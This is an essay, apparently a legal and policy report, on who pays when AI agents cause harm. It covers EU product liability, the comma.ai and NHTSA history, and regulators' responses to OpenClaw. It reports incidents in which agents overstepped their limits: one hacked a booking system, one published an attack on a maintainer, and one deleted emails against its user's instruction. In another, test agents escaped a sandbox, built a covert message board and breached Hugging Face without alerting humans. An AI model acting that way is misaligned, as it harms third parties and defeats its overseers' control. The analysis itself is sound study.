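### Compensation for defective software

In Europe the client could rely on national negligence law or on the Product Liability Directive, which the EU rewrote in 2024. The new version applies to products that go on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, and member states have until that date to put it into national law. The Commission also proposed EU rules for negligence claims involving AI, but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

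The directive imposes strict liability for defective products, and it counts software as a product even if customers only use it over the internet. M therefore couldn't argue, as it might in the United States, that it sells a service rather than a product.

A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts have to consider how people will foreseeably use it, what other products they can be expected to connect to it, and when it left the manufacturer's control. M can update a hosted model at any time, so M can't rely only on the model having been safe at launch.

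Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, counts as its manufacturer. If product safety law defines a substantial modification for that kind of product, the court uses that definition. Otherwise, a change is substantial if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's initial risk assessment didn't foresee, and also creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

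Without a sensitive purpose, added autonomy could meet this test more easily than the other EU tests. The AI Act defines substantial modification by reference to the high-risk requirements, so a court would probably apply the general test to a clean-up agent. Putting a model in a loop that deletes files without asking plainly increases the risk. Whether M foresaw the change depends on the model, but a developer that sells a model for unattended programming almost certainly foresaw a loop.

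The change must also happen outside M's control. If M authorised or consented to S's scaffold, the connection is within M's control, and the person who made it isn't a modifier in this sense. According to the directive's introductory notes, a manufacturer doesn't consent to a connection just by making it technically possible. Offering tool calls to any paying customer therefore wouldn't count as consent, though an official partnership with S might.

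It is debatable whether O modified M's model, since its weights stayed the same. A court might instead treat O's agent as a new product, with the model as a component. If a defective component makes the finished product defective, the makers of both are liable, but the component maker has a defence if the fault lies in the finished product's design. This is close to the American rule for parts, except that under EU law the client needn't prove that the maker of the finished product was careless.

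The directive doesn't cover free and open-source software that its authors develop or supply outside a commercial activity. Publishing code in an open repository doesn't by itself make the activity commercial. Charging a price does, and so does collecting users' personal data for purposes beyond improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. But if a company builds the free code into a product it sells, it is liable for defects in that code. A firm that sells a hosted version of OpenClaw can't defend itself by saying volunteers wrote the part that failed.

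### The archive under the directive

Suppose that O set up its agent in 2027, using a model that M released that spring. The directive compensates people for destroyed or corrupted data, including the cost of recovery, provided that they don't use the data for professional purposes. The client's €40,000 bill should qualify, because the client is a private individual, the photographs and letters had no business use, and nobody could restore them free of charge from a backup. The client would then avoid the American dispute over purely financial loss. O couldn't use the directive to claim for its own business files, and a client who had kept invoices among the photographs would probably get nothing for the invoices.

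The directive does not cover S, because S gave the scaffold away and, as far as the facts show, collected no data. The client therefore has no product claim against S, even though S's default setting, which let the agent run commands without asking, may have been the worst decision in the chain. The client could still try to sue S for negligence under national law, but S has no money.

O is the more promising defendant. The directive's definition of a manufacturer includes someone who develops a product for their own use, and O put its agent into service in the course of its business. A court could therefore hold O liable as the manufacturer of a defective agent. O would reply that it only downloaded a program and typed in a password, and that this isn't developing a product. That reply might succeed if O did nothing more, because installing software doesn't normally make a customer the manufacturer.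 It would be weaker if O had chosen the tools, written standing instructions for the agent and connected it to several of O's systems.

If O isn't a manufacturer, the client has to claim against M under the directive. M's model didn't misread anything, so M can argue that the deletion resulted from the missing approval step, a fault in somebody else's design of the agent. If that defence also succeeds, nobody is liable to the client under the directive, and the client is left with negligence and contract claims against O. Those claims are fairly strong here, but they wouldn't be if O had been careful.

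If the model had instead misread when the folder was last opened, the model itself might be defective, and M could be liable for the full €40,000. If O also counted as a manufacturer, the client could collect the whole sum from either of them. S's bad default wouldn't reduce what they owed the client, because under the directive a third party's contribution to the damage doesn't reduce liability. M's contract with O couldn't limit the client's claim either.

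The directive also makes such a claim easier to prove. Once the client has presented a plausible case, a court can order M and O to disclose relevant evidence, and it must presume that the product was defective if they refuse. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the client may only have to show that a defect, or its causal link to the damage, was likely. This would help considerably with a language model, because it is hard to establish why the model produced one command rather than another.

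If O had paid a company to host the agent, the client would have a simpler claim. The host would have built S's free code into something it sold, so it would probably be the manufacturer of the finished product, whatever S's licence said. Whether an injured person has a strict liability claim over the same scaffold's dangerous default can therefore depend on whether a business sold the agent ready-made or its operator installed the free version.

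The client would also be worse off if the products were older. If M released its model in the summer of 2026 and O built its agent in January 2027, the new rules could apply to the agent but not to the model, unless M had substantially modified the model since. A claim over the model would fall under the 1985 directive, which doesn't mention software and has no separate category for lost data.

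## How regulators dealt with self-driving kits and with open agent software

The EU's new product liability rules don't cover S, because S gave the scaffold away. An American company similarly gave away a self-driving kit for cars in 2016, a month after a regulator asked whether the kit was safe. It sells a successor today. The company's history is one of the few practical tests of requiring the seller of added autonomy to satisfy a public authority. In 2026 regulators faced a similar problem with OpenClaw, agent software that was free from the start.

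### The Comma One

The programmer George Hotz founded comma.ai in 2015. In September 2016 he presented the Comma One, a $999 box for certain Honda and Acura cars, with a $24 monthly subscription. *The delicate balance between brilliance, safety and arrogance* (Tobe, 2016) describes a device that replaced the rear-view mirror, added a camera, and connected to the car's radar, steering, brakes and accelerator. These cars could already steer and brake on electronic command, so the box needed no motors of its own. *Comma.ai cancels comma-one add-on box after threats from NHTSA* (Robohub, 2016) explains that the box sent those commands over the car's internal network.

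California's DMV had sent Hotz a cease-and-desist letter that January. According to Fortune's *This Self-Driving Car Startup Just Shelved Its Device* (2016), he answered that the state's requirements didn't apply because a driver had to supervise the system constantly. *Comma.ai Cancels Comma One Semi-Autonomous Driving Kit* (Crowe, 2016) reprints a 20 October blog post in which comma.ai made a similar argument. The company called the kit an upgrade to Honda's own lane keeping and cruise control, and argued that it should be legal wherever those were. It also guaranteed that the driver could take back control at once by pressing a pedal or the cancel button, and that the kit's commands would stay within the limits Honda used.

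The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) wrote to Hotz a week later, on 27 October. The agency's powers don't depend on how autonomous a product is. In the passage Tobe quotes, NHTSA told Hotz that his upgrade was motor vehicle equipment, which made his company an equipment manufacturer with duties under federal safety law. It urged him to delay sales until he could ensure that the kit was safe. The agency said that telling drivers they remained responsible wasn't enough, because there was "a high likelihood that some drivers" would use the kit for more than its intended purpose.

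This is nearly the opposite of the rule in Robinson, where the manufacturer's knowledge didn't count against it. The court in Robinson was deciding who should pay for an injury, while NHTSA was deciding whether to ask questions before the kit had injured anyone.

The regulator asked 15 questions in a "special order" that came with the letter. Tatarevic prints them all in *These Are The 15 Questions That Caused George Hotz to Cancel*. The last column of the table gives invented equivalents for S's scaffold.

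| Questions | What NHTSA asked | What a regulator might ask S |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | How do people install and use the kit, and how do its features differ from the car's own? | What does the scaffold add to the model, and what instructions come with it? |
| 4–6 | On which roads, at what speeds and in what traffic and weather is it safe? What tests support that, and what shuts it off? | On what kinds of files can it run unattended? What tests support that, and what stops it? |
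| 7–10 | Which cars does it support, and what does it do in others? Does it have side effects, or affect compliance with federal standards? | Which models has S tested, and what happens with the rest? |
| 11–12 | Does it block or replace the mirror that federal rules require? | (No obvious equivalent) |
| 13–14 | When will sales and shipping start, and through which shops? | When and where will S publish it? |
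| 15 | Is there any other evidence of safety? | The same |

Hotz had until 10 November to answer under oath. The threatened fine of up to $21,000 a day applied only if he didn't answer, although Zaleski (2017), in *This Man Wants To Open Source Your Car*, describes it as a penalty for putting untested technology on the road. At $21,000 a day, the $3.1 million that comma.ai had raised would have lasted about five months. NHTSA also warned that it could prohibit sales if it found the device defective, though it hadn't made such a finding.

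Hotz cancelled the Comma One the next day. He complained on Twitter that the agency had opened with threats and had not tried to start a dialogue.

Observers disagreed about whether he had a point. Tatarevic thought comma.ai could have answered every question in a day. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicle Company Shuts Down in Fear of Regulation* (2016) also described most of the questions as fairly ordinary, and the mirror as the kit's fatal flaw. But Brad Templeton, a consultant on self-driving cars, argued in the Robohub article that Tesla's Autopilot could never have started under such rules, that they favour companies with compliance departments, and that nobody can fully explain why a neural network steers as it does.

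Tatarevic is clearly right that the questions about the installation manual and the sales date are easy to answer. The questions about testing, side effects and unsupported cars are easy only for a company that has already done the work. A company that hasn't would have to admit it under oath, which may have been the most useful thing about these questions. Templeton's worry about small firms is harder to dismiss, since 15 sworn answers would take S about as much effort as they would take Google.

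### The free release

On 30 November 2016, comma.ai published its driving software, openpilot, and plans for a device that hobbyists could build. According to Korosec (2016), in *This Famous iPhone Hacker Is Releasing His Self-Driving Software Into the Wild*, the company did this to get around regulators and improve the software faster. Within half a day, people on the project's forum were working on versions for older Teslas and the Ford Fusion. NHTSA had no comment.

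NHTSA's power over comma.ai had depended on the company offering a device for sale. Once comma.ai published the plans instead, there was no product for sale, no sales date, and no fixed list of supported cars. The closest thing to a manufacturer was whoever assembled the parts, usually someone with one car. Federal law forbids manufacturers, dealers and repair shops to disable required safety equipment, but it doesn't stop owners from doing so to their own cars. NHTSA could send Hotz 15 questions, but it could hardly question every hobbyist who built the device. Publishing the plans may not have put comma.ai itself beyond the agency's reach, though NHTSA doesn't seem to have tested this.

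Hotz's giveaway was partly self-interested. He told Korosec that he wanted to own a network of self-driving cars, and compared his plan to Google's decision to give away Gmail and Android. Each hobbyist would send back driving data, and 100 of them would give comma.ai the second-largest such network, behind Tesla's. S got nothing from O. Because of that difference, a company that copied Hotz's plan in Europe today might be liable under the product liability directive, though S isn't.

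### Ten years of openpilot

Comma.ai was selling hardware again within a year. By August 2017 it offered the panda, an $88 connector that plugs into a car's diagnostic port, while openpilot remained a free download. Hotz told Zaleski that 73 drivers were using it. Shihadeh (2025), the company's product chief, announced the 10,000th sale of a later device, the comma 3X. Its successor, the comma four, costs $999, the same as the original Comma One, and comes with the most commonly installed driving software already stored on it. As of February 2026, comma.ai's list *openpilot supports 325+ vehicles* (2026) covered brands from Acura to Toyota.

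NHTSA therefore did more to delay this product than to stop it. Its 2016 reasoning seems to cover the comma four too, but the agency has apparently taken no public action against the company since. It may be satisfied with the newer devices, or may have been busy with Tesla.

In *Safety*, part of its documentation, Comma.ai describes openpilot as still only a Level 2 system. Pressing the brake or the cancel button must return control immediately, and the car mustn't change course too fast for the driver to react. At the steering limit, the car takes 0.9 seconds to move one metre sideways, and at 70 mph it travels about 28 metres in that time. An attentive driver can probably react in time, but someone looking at a phone might not, so a camera watches the driver and the system sounds an alert when it detects distraction. The company still supplies openpilot with no warranty of fitness for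 any purpose.

As comma.ai explains in *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, the code that enforces these limits runs on the panda, a separate unit between the software and the car, so the limits don't depend on the neural network that controls the steering. If the network outputs a command for a violent swerve, the panda blocks it. Users can therefore replace the network, the screen or the tuning without losing this protection, as long as they don't change the panda's code or the driver monitoring.

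NHTSA's letter may not be why comma.ai added driver monitoring, although the agency had worried about exactly this kind of misuse. The company says it followed the practice of GM and Tesla, and fatal crashes involving Autopilot would have given it reason enough. The other two limits closely resemble the guarantees in the blog post that Hotz published before the letter arrived.

### Altered copies

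Anyone can alter free software and publish the result, which programmers call a fork. Comma.ai prohibits forks of openpilot from weakening the driver monitoring or the checks on excessive steering and braking. A fork that changes the core safety code must still pass all of the safety tests and can't use the openpilot name. Comma.ai bans forks that break these rules, and their users, from its servers.

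Some developers follow this policy, and others don't. *Prohibited Safety Modifications*, published by sunnypilot, another version of openpilot, adopts it and threatens to ban offenders from sunnypilot's own channels too. Apilot can still be downloaded, although its page warns that comma.ai lists it as unsafe, probably because of changes to the driver monitoring, and that a device that uploads data will be banned. The page also says that users are responsible for any accidents they have, and advises anyone with doubts not to install the software.

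A ban is a fairly weak sanction because openpilot runs in the car, and a banned device presumably keeps steering. M has a stronger sanction against agents that use its hosted model. If M cuts off O's account, O's agent stops working until O finds another model.

### What nobody knows about crashes

There seems to be no public NHTSA investigation of a crash involving openpilot. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) counts 46 special crash investigations of Teslas that were using self-driving or driver-assistance technology, more than a dozen of which involved at least one death. This difference doesn't establish that openpilot is safer, partly because Tesla has many more cars.

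Comma.ai's website has claimed more than 100 million miles driven, 56% of them with openpilot engaged. US roads see about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, we would expect about 0.7 deaths in 56 million miles, so a kit as dangerous as ordinary driving would have about an even chance of no deaths. Komo repeats a later figure of more than 300 million miles in a company profile. With the same share engaged, we would expect two deaths, and the chance of none would be about one in eight. These estimates assume an average mix of roads, but drivers probably use openpilot mostly on motorways, where deaths are rarer, so a record with no deaths would be even weaker evidence of safety.

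The record also may not be clean. If a Toyota with a comma four hits a lorry, the police may record a Toyota, and Toyota may never learn that the owner had added a kit. Comma.ai may not learn of the crash either if the owner runs a fork that never connects to its servers. The gap exists even for carmakers' own systems. NTSB (2026), an investigation report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, lists among its safety issues the lack of federal requirements for data recording and manufacturers' inadequate awareness of crashes involving partial automation.

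Independent ratings measure how well a system works and keeps its driver attentive, though the two described here don't measure crashes. In 2020 Consumer Reports, a product-testing organisation, ranked openpilot above Tesla's Autopilot and GM's Super Cruise. According to The Drive, openpilot scored well on driver engagement because of its camera. In a later Consumer Reports test of 12 systems, Ford came first with 84 points and carmakers' own systems took the top five places, according to Motor1's *Ford BlueCruise, GM Super Cruise Rank Highest In Consumer Reports ADA Test*.

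### The Autopilot Buddy

NHTSA dealt more bluntly with another add-on, the Autopilot Buddy, which stopped a Tesla from detecting that the driver's hands were off the wheel. Its seller marketed it as a "nag reduction device". NHTSA's *CONSUMER ADVISORY* (2018) reports that the agency sent the seller a cease-and-desist letter in June 2018. The company had ten days to certify that it had ended all marketing, sales and distribution in the United States.

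NHTSA treated both products as motor vehicle equipment, but it asked Hotz how his kit worked and told the Buddy's seller to stop selling it. The difference is easy to defend, because a driving kit's safety depends on how well it is built, while good engineering doesn't make a device safer if its main function is to disable a safeguard.

The closest equivalent for agents would be a plug-in that automatically clicks "yes" on every approval prompt. A regulator could ban its sale without judging how good agents are in general. A scaffold that lets its owner switch off the prompts is a harder case, because the same setting is reasonable on an empty test machine. A ban would also probably be hard to enforce against a plug-in published anonymously, since a few lines of code can be distributed without the stock and order website that the Buddy's seller had.

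### Regulators and OpenClaw

In 2026 several governments responded to open agent software, mostly with advice. Chinese authorities were the first to go into detail. On 10 March China's computer network emergency response centre warned that OpenClaw's weak default settings could lead to stolen passwords or accidental deletion of data (TechNode, 2026).

The next day a platform under the industry ministry published "six dos and six don'ts", which Caixin's *Tech Brief (March 12): MIIT Warns of Security Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) summarises in English. The full Chinese text, in Huanqiu's *工信部:使用“龙虾”“六要六不要”!* (2026), covers office work, software development, personal assistants and financial trading. It advises users to give the agent the least access it needs, never run it from an administrator's account, keep detailed logging on, and confirm or approve important actions such as deleting files.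 It also says that companies should keep unapproved copies off their internal networks and that trading agents need an emergency cut-off in case they place orders uncontrollably.

O would have kept the client's archive if it had followed the advice about access and approval. The ministry's platform addressed operators and users, meaning the government bodies, companies and individuals who run the software. This is a little odd, because OpenClaw's developers, rather than the people who run it, chose its defaults.

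Chinese guidance went further on 22 March, when the emergency response centre and an industry association published recommendations for individual users, enterprises, cloud providers and developers. *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks* (Cui, 2026) reports that they advised individuals to install OpenClaw only on a dedicated device or in an isolated environment, and to keep sensitive personal data out of it. They also advised cloud providers to assess its security and build in safeguards. The advice to cloud providers is promising because a company that hosts OpenClaw for thousands of customers can change the defaults for all of them, and regulators can inspect its business.

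The Dutch data protection authority warned about OpenClaw on 12 February. According to Security Management, the authority said that making software open source doesn't relieve the developer or the user of the duty to limit risks beforehand, and it wants the EU to clarify that autonomous agents fall under the AI Act. This position puts some responsibility on S, at least in principle, but the warning isn't binding and the authority's main powers concern personal data.

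The Dutch government added its view on 29 April in answers to a member of parliament (Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Zwinkels (CDA) aan de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken* (2026)). One risk state secretary Aerdts named is that it becomes unclear who is responsible for what an assistant does. The rest of the answers mostly describe the duties that the AI Act already places on providers and model developers. For now, Aerdts advised everyone to be very cautious with OpenClaw and not to use it on systems holding private or confidential data. Singapore's cybersecurity agency also warned about OpenClaw in May (CSA Singapore's *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026)).

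Britain's privacy regulator went to the model developers instead. *AI agents* (Neely, 2026) reports that in October the regulator made enquiries with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta about tests in which agents had reportedly bypassed protections and reached outside systems. An official said that an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance". The regulator hasn't found anyone in breach. Of these responses, this one is most like NHTSA's questions to Hotz, except that the regulator approached companies in M's position rather than anyone in S's.

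### American standards work

American agencies have mostly tried to help companies agree on standards. In February 2026, NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* set out a programme of industry-led standards, open protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. The identity work was still at an early stage in the autumn, when Booth (2026) wrote about design principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. In November NIST published a draft catalogue of attacks on agents and defences against them, and asked for comments by 18 December. NIST (2026) intends the catalogue for people who design, develop, deploy, evaluate or govern such systems, so it covers nearly everyone in the chain.

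NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is voluntary too, and mainly addresses organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though it may also apply to deployers. ("Super intelligence", or SI, is the current administration's term for AI.)

None of this settles who should do what. In May, more than 400 people attended a NIST workshop on handling AI incidents. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces the resulting report, which lists clarifying responsibilities "across model developers, deployers, and users" as future work. These categories omit the scaffold developer, unless it counts as a deployer despite never having run the software for anyone else.

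In these official statements, no authority ordered OpenClaw's developers to answer questions or change a setting, probably because most of these authorities can reach the users more easily. A Chinese ministry can tell a state enterprise in Shanghai what to install, but it has little power over a foundation with volunteers around the world. When there is no seller to write to, authorities are left with advising users, and the advice works only to the extent that users heed it.

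### Limits of the comparison with cars

Unlike a scaffold, the Comma One made the decisions itself. Comma.ai trained the software that chose where to steer, and Honda's car carried out the commands. In O's agent, the original product, M's model, chooses the commands, and the added scaffold carries them out. NHTSA could put all its questions about testing to Comma.ai. S couldn't answer similar questions alone, because M has much of the evidence about how the model behaves. A regulator that copied the special order for agents would have to send it to both S and M.

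Cars also have a mandatory safety regime, under which NHTSA could demand sworn answers, order recalls and point to a specific standard for mirrors. American law gives no agency comparable powers over software that might delete a stranger's photographs. But even for cars, the NTSB complains of an overall lack of federal guidelines for how partial automation should work. If Hotz had mounted his box below the mirror, NHTSA would have had only its general power over defects, and would have had to show that the kit was unsafe. A regulator with powers over scaffolds but no standards for them would probably have to show this in every case.

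Anyone who uses openpilot on a public road is supposed to have a licence, usually has insurance, can press the brake, and will be in the car if it crashes. O's employee had passed no test, wasn't watching, and lost nothing when the client's folder disappeared. Supervision is therefore likely to work worse for agents than for cars. Templeton thought it was a problem even in cars, because drivers rely more on such a system as it improves.

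Openpilot spread slowly because each copy needs a compatible car and a device to connect to it. It had 73 drivers nine months after its release, and no single comma.ai device model reached 10,000 sales until 2025. The OpenClaw project claimed more than three million users by April 2026, about five months after its release, according to Khaleej Times' *AI 'agent' fever comes with lurking security threats* (2026). That figure may well be exaggerated, but even a tenth of it would be 30 times the number of drivers comma.ai claims. NHTSA had a hardware seller to approach if something went wrong, and it had years to watch a small fleet grow, while a regulator of agents may have a few weeks.

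Danger is also easier to define for a car than for a software agent. Comma.ai can limit swerves to one metre in 0.9 seconds because any faster swerve is dangerous, whatever the reason for it. But an agent uses the same command to delete a folder of scratch files as to delete a client's archive, so a limit on the command alone can't block one without blocking the other.

### What carries over

NHTSA's objection to the disclaimer applies beyond cars. Telling customers to pay attention isn't a safety measure if the seller knows that many of them won't. S's documentation could tell people to supervise the agent at all times, but S shipped the scaffold to run commands without asking by default, which makes supervision unlikely. A regulator could reasonably ask S to explain that choice even if no law made S liable for the result.

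Part of the panda's design can also be used in a scaffold. A small separate component can check each command before it runs, and neither the model nor a plug-in can change it. It can't recognise an important folder, but it could move deleted files to a bin for 30 days or refuse to delete more than 100 files without approval. Either rule would probably have saved the client's archive, and S could write it without knowing anything about M's model. As comma.ai found with Apilot, somebody will remove such a component if the code is free. Most people won't, and anyone who does makes a much clearer choice than O did by never opening the settings.

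Regulators still had a company to approach after the free release, because comma.ai soon had hardware to sell and servers to run. Free scaffolds also have businesses around them, including hosts such as Kilo and the companies that sell access to models. A regulator could ask those businesses to refuse agents that lack basic limits, as comma.ai refuses bad forks. M's refusal would have more effect, but it wouldn't affect agents that run on downloaded models.

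A regulator could also start collecting data on agents much earlier. Ten years after the Comma One, nobody outside comma.ai can work out openpilot's crash rate, and perhaps nobody inside can either. Road deaths are so rare that measuring their rate would take hundreds of millions of recorded miles. Ordinary accidents with agents may be far more common. If one clean-up in 500 destroyed something valuable, as assumed in the earlier examples, 5,000 logged clean-ups would contain about ten such cases, enough for a rough estimate. The logs would record what the agent deleted, but somebody would still have to notice that a deleted folder mattered and report it.

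## What incidents and lawsuits show about tracing harm and getting paid

A complete log of what an agent deleted helps only someone who knows whose log to ask for. In the hypothetical case, the client already knew O and could send it the bill. Some of the people affected by real agents in 2026 had much less information. The table shows who supplied each part in five incidents and who has answered for the result so far.

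| Incident | Model | Scaffold | Who ran it | Who has answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place taken in an Australian fitness class | Unknown | Unknown | A customer | Apparently nobody |
| Blog post attacking a volunteer programmer | Several companies' models | OpenClaw | Someone anonymous | The operator, by message and without a name |
| Deleted inbox | Unknown | OpenClaw | The inbox's owner | The owner bore the loss |
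| Break-in at Hugging Face | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI, which faces two lawsuits over it |
| Shopping on Amazon | On Perplexity's servers | Perplexity | Individual shoppers | Nobody so far |

### A place in a fitness class

Axios reported in August that a man in Australia asked his AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped another person from the class. Axios doesn't name the model or the scaffold, and there is no sign of a lawsuit.

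The person who lost the place may have seen only a cancelled booking and blamed the gym. To find out who cancelled it, the gym would need a log showing that neither this customer nor its staff had done so. With that log, the gym could identify the agent's user fairly quickly, because the agent had booked the place for him. Identifying the companies behind the agent would be harder, since that information was probably on his computer.

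A class might cost €20, less than an hour of a technician's time. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that American courts are unlikely to hold AI makers strictly liable if they see AI as socially useful. To recover that €20, the customer would then have to prove that a company had been careless in its testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. A regulator or a group claim might succeed if the same agent had taken places from thousands of people, but somebody would first have to notice that the cases were connected.

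### An agent with no name on it

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a free and widely used program for drawing charts. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent using the name MJ Rathbun proposed a small change to make the code faster. Shambaugh rejected it because the project wants each contribution to have a human behind it who understands the change. The agent looked up his earlier work and published a blog post that accused him of prejudice and gatekeeping.

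Nothing on the account showed whose agent it was. Anyone can open an account with an email address, and OpenClaw runs on its owner's computer, so there wasn't necessarily a hosting company to ask. Shambaugh used his blog to ask the operator to contact him, and about a week later someone did so anonymously. The operator described the agent as a social experiment in contributing to scientific software, and claimed not to have ordered the post or read it before it was published.

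The operator had also switched between models from several companies, so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. A model developer that wanted to help Shambaugh would have had only part of the information.

The best evidence of why the agent behaved as it did was a file of standing instructions, which encouraged it to hold strong opinions and not back down. Shambaugh could read the file only because the operator chose to share it. OpenClaw also lets an agent edit this file, so without a change history nobody can be sure which lines a person wrote.

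Shambaugh could have sued an unnamed defendant and asked a court to order the code-hosting site to reveal who held the account. American courts allow this but usually require a plausible claim first, and much of the post was opinion, which defamation law protects. The operator was more helpful than most people would be, but as far as is publicly known, still hasn't been identified. If responsibility rests with the operator, one who deliberately hides can therefore escape it just by staying quiet.

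Tracing harm is much easier when the operator is also the victim. In the same month, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, told her OpenClaw agent to suggest emails to delete but to do nothing until she approved. It started deleting them anyway, and she had to run to her computer to stop it. She concluded that her inbox was so large that the scaffold had condensed the conversation and lost her instruction. If she was right, the fault lay mainly in how the scaffold shortened the agent's history, as with the dropped answer options in Gringras's experiment. She could reach this conclusion because she had the whole conversation. Someone else whose emails the agent had deleted would have had to rely on her account.

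### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

The break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, happened while OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its GPT-5.6 Sol model and a more capable unreleased one, according to City & State PA (2026). OpenAI had trained the models, set up the test and run the agents, so it was M, S and O at once, and no chain of suppliers was involved.

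Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) summarizes the first lawsuit's account of the breach. The complaint relies heavily on OpenAI's own technical report and a separate report by METR, the evaluator whose questionnaire came up earlier.

OpenAI ran the tests without the filters that normally keep its models from high-risk hacking. The agents should have had no internet access, only an internal copy of a software tool called Artifactory. They turned it into a covert message board, and by 26 May they had used a flaw in it to get online. On 26 June they took administrator control of it. OpenAI took the compromised copy down on 5 July and resumed the tests two days later, and the agents soon built a new message board.

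On 10 and 11 July, agents used leaked credentials to request access to private datasets at Hugging Face. They then uploaded a malicious dataset that made Hugging Face's servers disclose confidential information, including more credentials. Within 13 hours, they had gone from running code in one small part of the company's systems to having administrator access across several clusters of machines. According to the complaint, about 700 agents were involved.

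This is a far more complete record than anyone has for the fitness class. It includes reasoning in which some agents called their own conduct "out of scope and unethical", though none of them tried to alert a human. If three companies had supplied the parts, the reasoning might have been on M's servers and the commands on O's computers, and each company could have kept its part of the record private until a court ordered it to disclose it.

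But OpenAI mostly decided what the public would learn. More than a dozen state attorneys general asked it to preserve documents about the incident, as Axios reported, which suggests that they didn't want to rely on published reports alone. Most victims won't get reports like these at all. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, mentions tens of thousands of other possible examples of agents misbehaving. Anthropic's models also breached other organisations during tests, according to Stan (2026), in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*

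### Two lawsuits, neither by the victim

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit, sued OpenAI in a California court on 29 September, with the law firm Gerstein Harrow. LASST claims that OpenAI broke the state's hacking law, which forbids accessing computers "knowingly and without permission", and so committed an unlawful business practice. It also claims that OpenAI's practices are unfair because the company disabled safeguards, gave the agents tasks they couldn't solve as intended and left others to deal with the consequences.

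LASST had to show an injury of its own. It says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators and the public about the incident. California's highest court accepted a similar argument in 2023, when a doctors' association sued the insurer Aetna over a policy that had taken up its staff's time.

The suit relies on AB 316, which bars defendants in California from blaming an AI's autonomy, but LASST still has to show that OpenAI acted "knowingly". OpenAI can argue that nobody at the company knew the agents would enter Hugging Face's systems, because that defense doesn't depend on the AI's autonomy. According to Lotz, LASST alleges that employees or officers caused the access with actual knowledge or "in willful blindness". LASST's best fact is probably that OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July, after taking down a tool that its agents had taken over. The restart is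 good evidence that OpenAI knew its agents could escape, but weaker evidence that it knew where they would go.

LASST is seeking an injunction, and private plaintiffs can't win damages under the unfair competition statute. One of the orders it seeks would forbid OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers without authorisation, through agents or otherwise. The hacking law already forbids this, but breaking a court order has quicker consequences. In a later dispute over the order, the parties would presumably argue about "knowingly" again.

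California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a separate suit on 16 November, alleging that OpenAI created a public nuisance by developing dangerous models without the necessary safeguards and misled people about safety. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. Public nuisance claims cover conduct that endangers a whole community, so the state doesn't need to show that it lost anything to the hack.

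OpenAI calls LASST's suit "completely without merit". It told Bonta that he had singled it out over a problem every major AI lab has found, and pointed to its published reports and strengthened safeguards. Neither case seems to have produced a ruling yet.

Hugging Face hasn't sued. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, called it the obvious plaintiff and said there were "structural reasons" for this, but didn't explain them. One reason may be that Hugging Face hosts models from other AI companies, including OpenAI, and would rather not fight those companies in court. If both lawsuits succeed, OpenAI will have to test its models differently and may owe money to the state, but Hugging Face will still have paid for its own clean-up.

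### Who accesses a website through an agent

OpenAI never asked its agents to enter Hugging Face. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, Amazon objected to an agent that was doing what its user wanted.

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet with an optional agent, the Assistant. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, explains how the Assistant shops. The browser runs on the user's computer and loads Amazon's pages. The Assistant takes screenshots of the pages and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to click but never contact Amazon's servers directly.

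In March 2026, a trial court ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of Amazon accounts. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, cancelled the order on 4 August. The federal hacking law applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and the judges read "whoever" to mean a person. They held that the Assistant is a tool, so the shopper is the one accessing Amazon. Amazon's claim under California's hacking law failed for the same reason.

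Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider its ruling and called the Assistant "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026)). The case went back to the trial court, and Amazon can still try to enforce its terms of service.

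The judges ruled only that Amazon was unlikely to win its hacking claims, and the law firm Ropes & Gray stresses in *Tool or Intruder* (2026) that the decision rested on the facts presented. A company whose agent visits websites from the company's servers might get a different ruling, because its own machines would be connecting to the sites.

But O's agent works in much the same way, with M's model in place of Perplexity's servers. The court held that receiving screenshots and sending instructions doesn't by itself count as entering Amazon's servers. If O's agent broke into somebody's system, M could use the same argument against a hacking claim, but it wouldn't protect M from a claim that it had trained or tested the model carelessly.

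This reasoning could leave nobody liable under the federal hacking law in the fitness class case. The agent isn't a person, and its maker didn't access the booking system. The user did, but the law requires intent, and he may only have wanted the agent to watch for cancellations. The person who lost the place would need another claim, such as negligence.

The ruling may have mixed effects on LASST's suit. OpenAI both made and used the agents, so it can't attribute their actions to a separate user, such as a shopper. But it can argue that it asked them to pass a test and never directed them to Hugging Face. The state court isn't bound by a federal court's reading of California law and could read the word "access" more broadly.

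### The records a claimant needs

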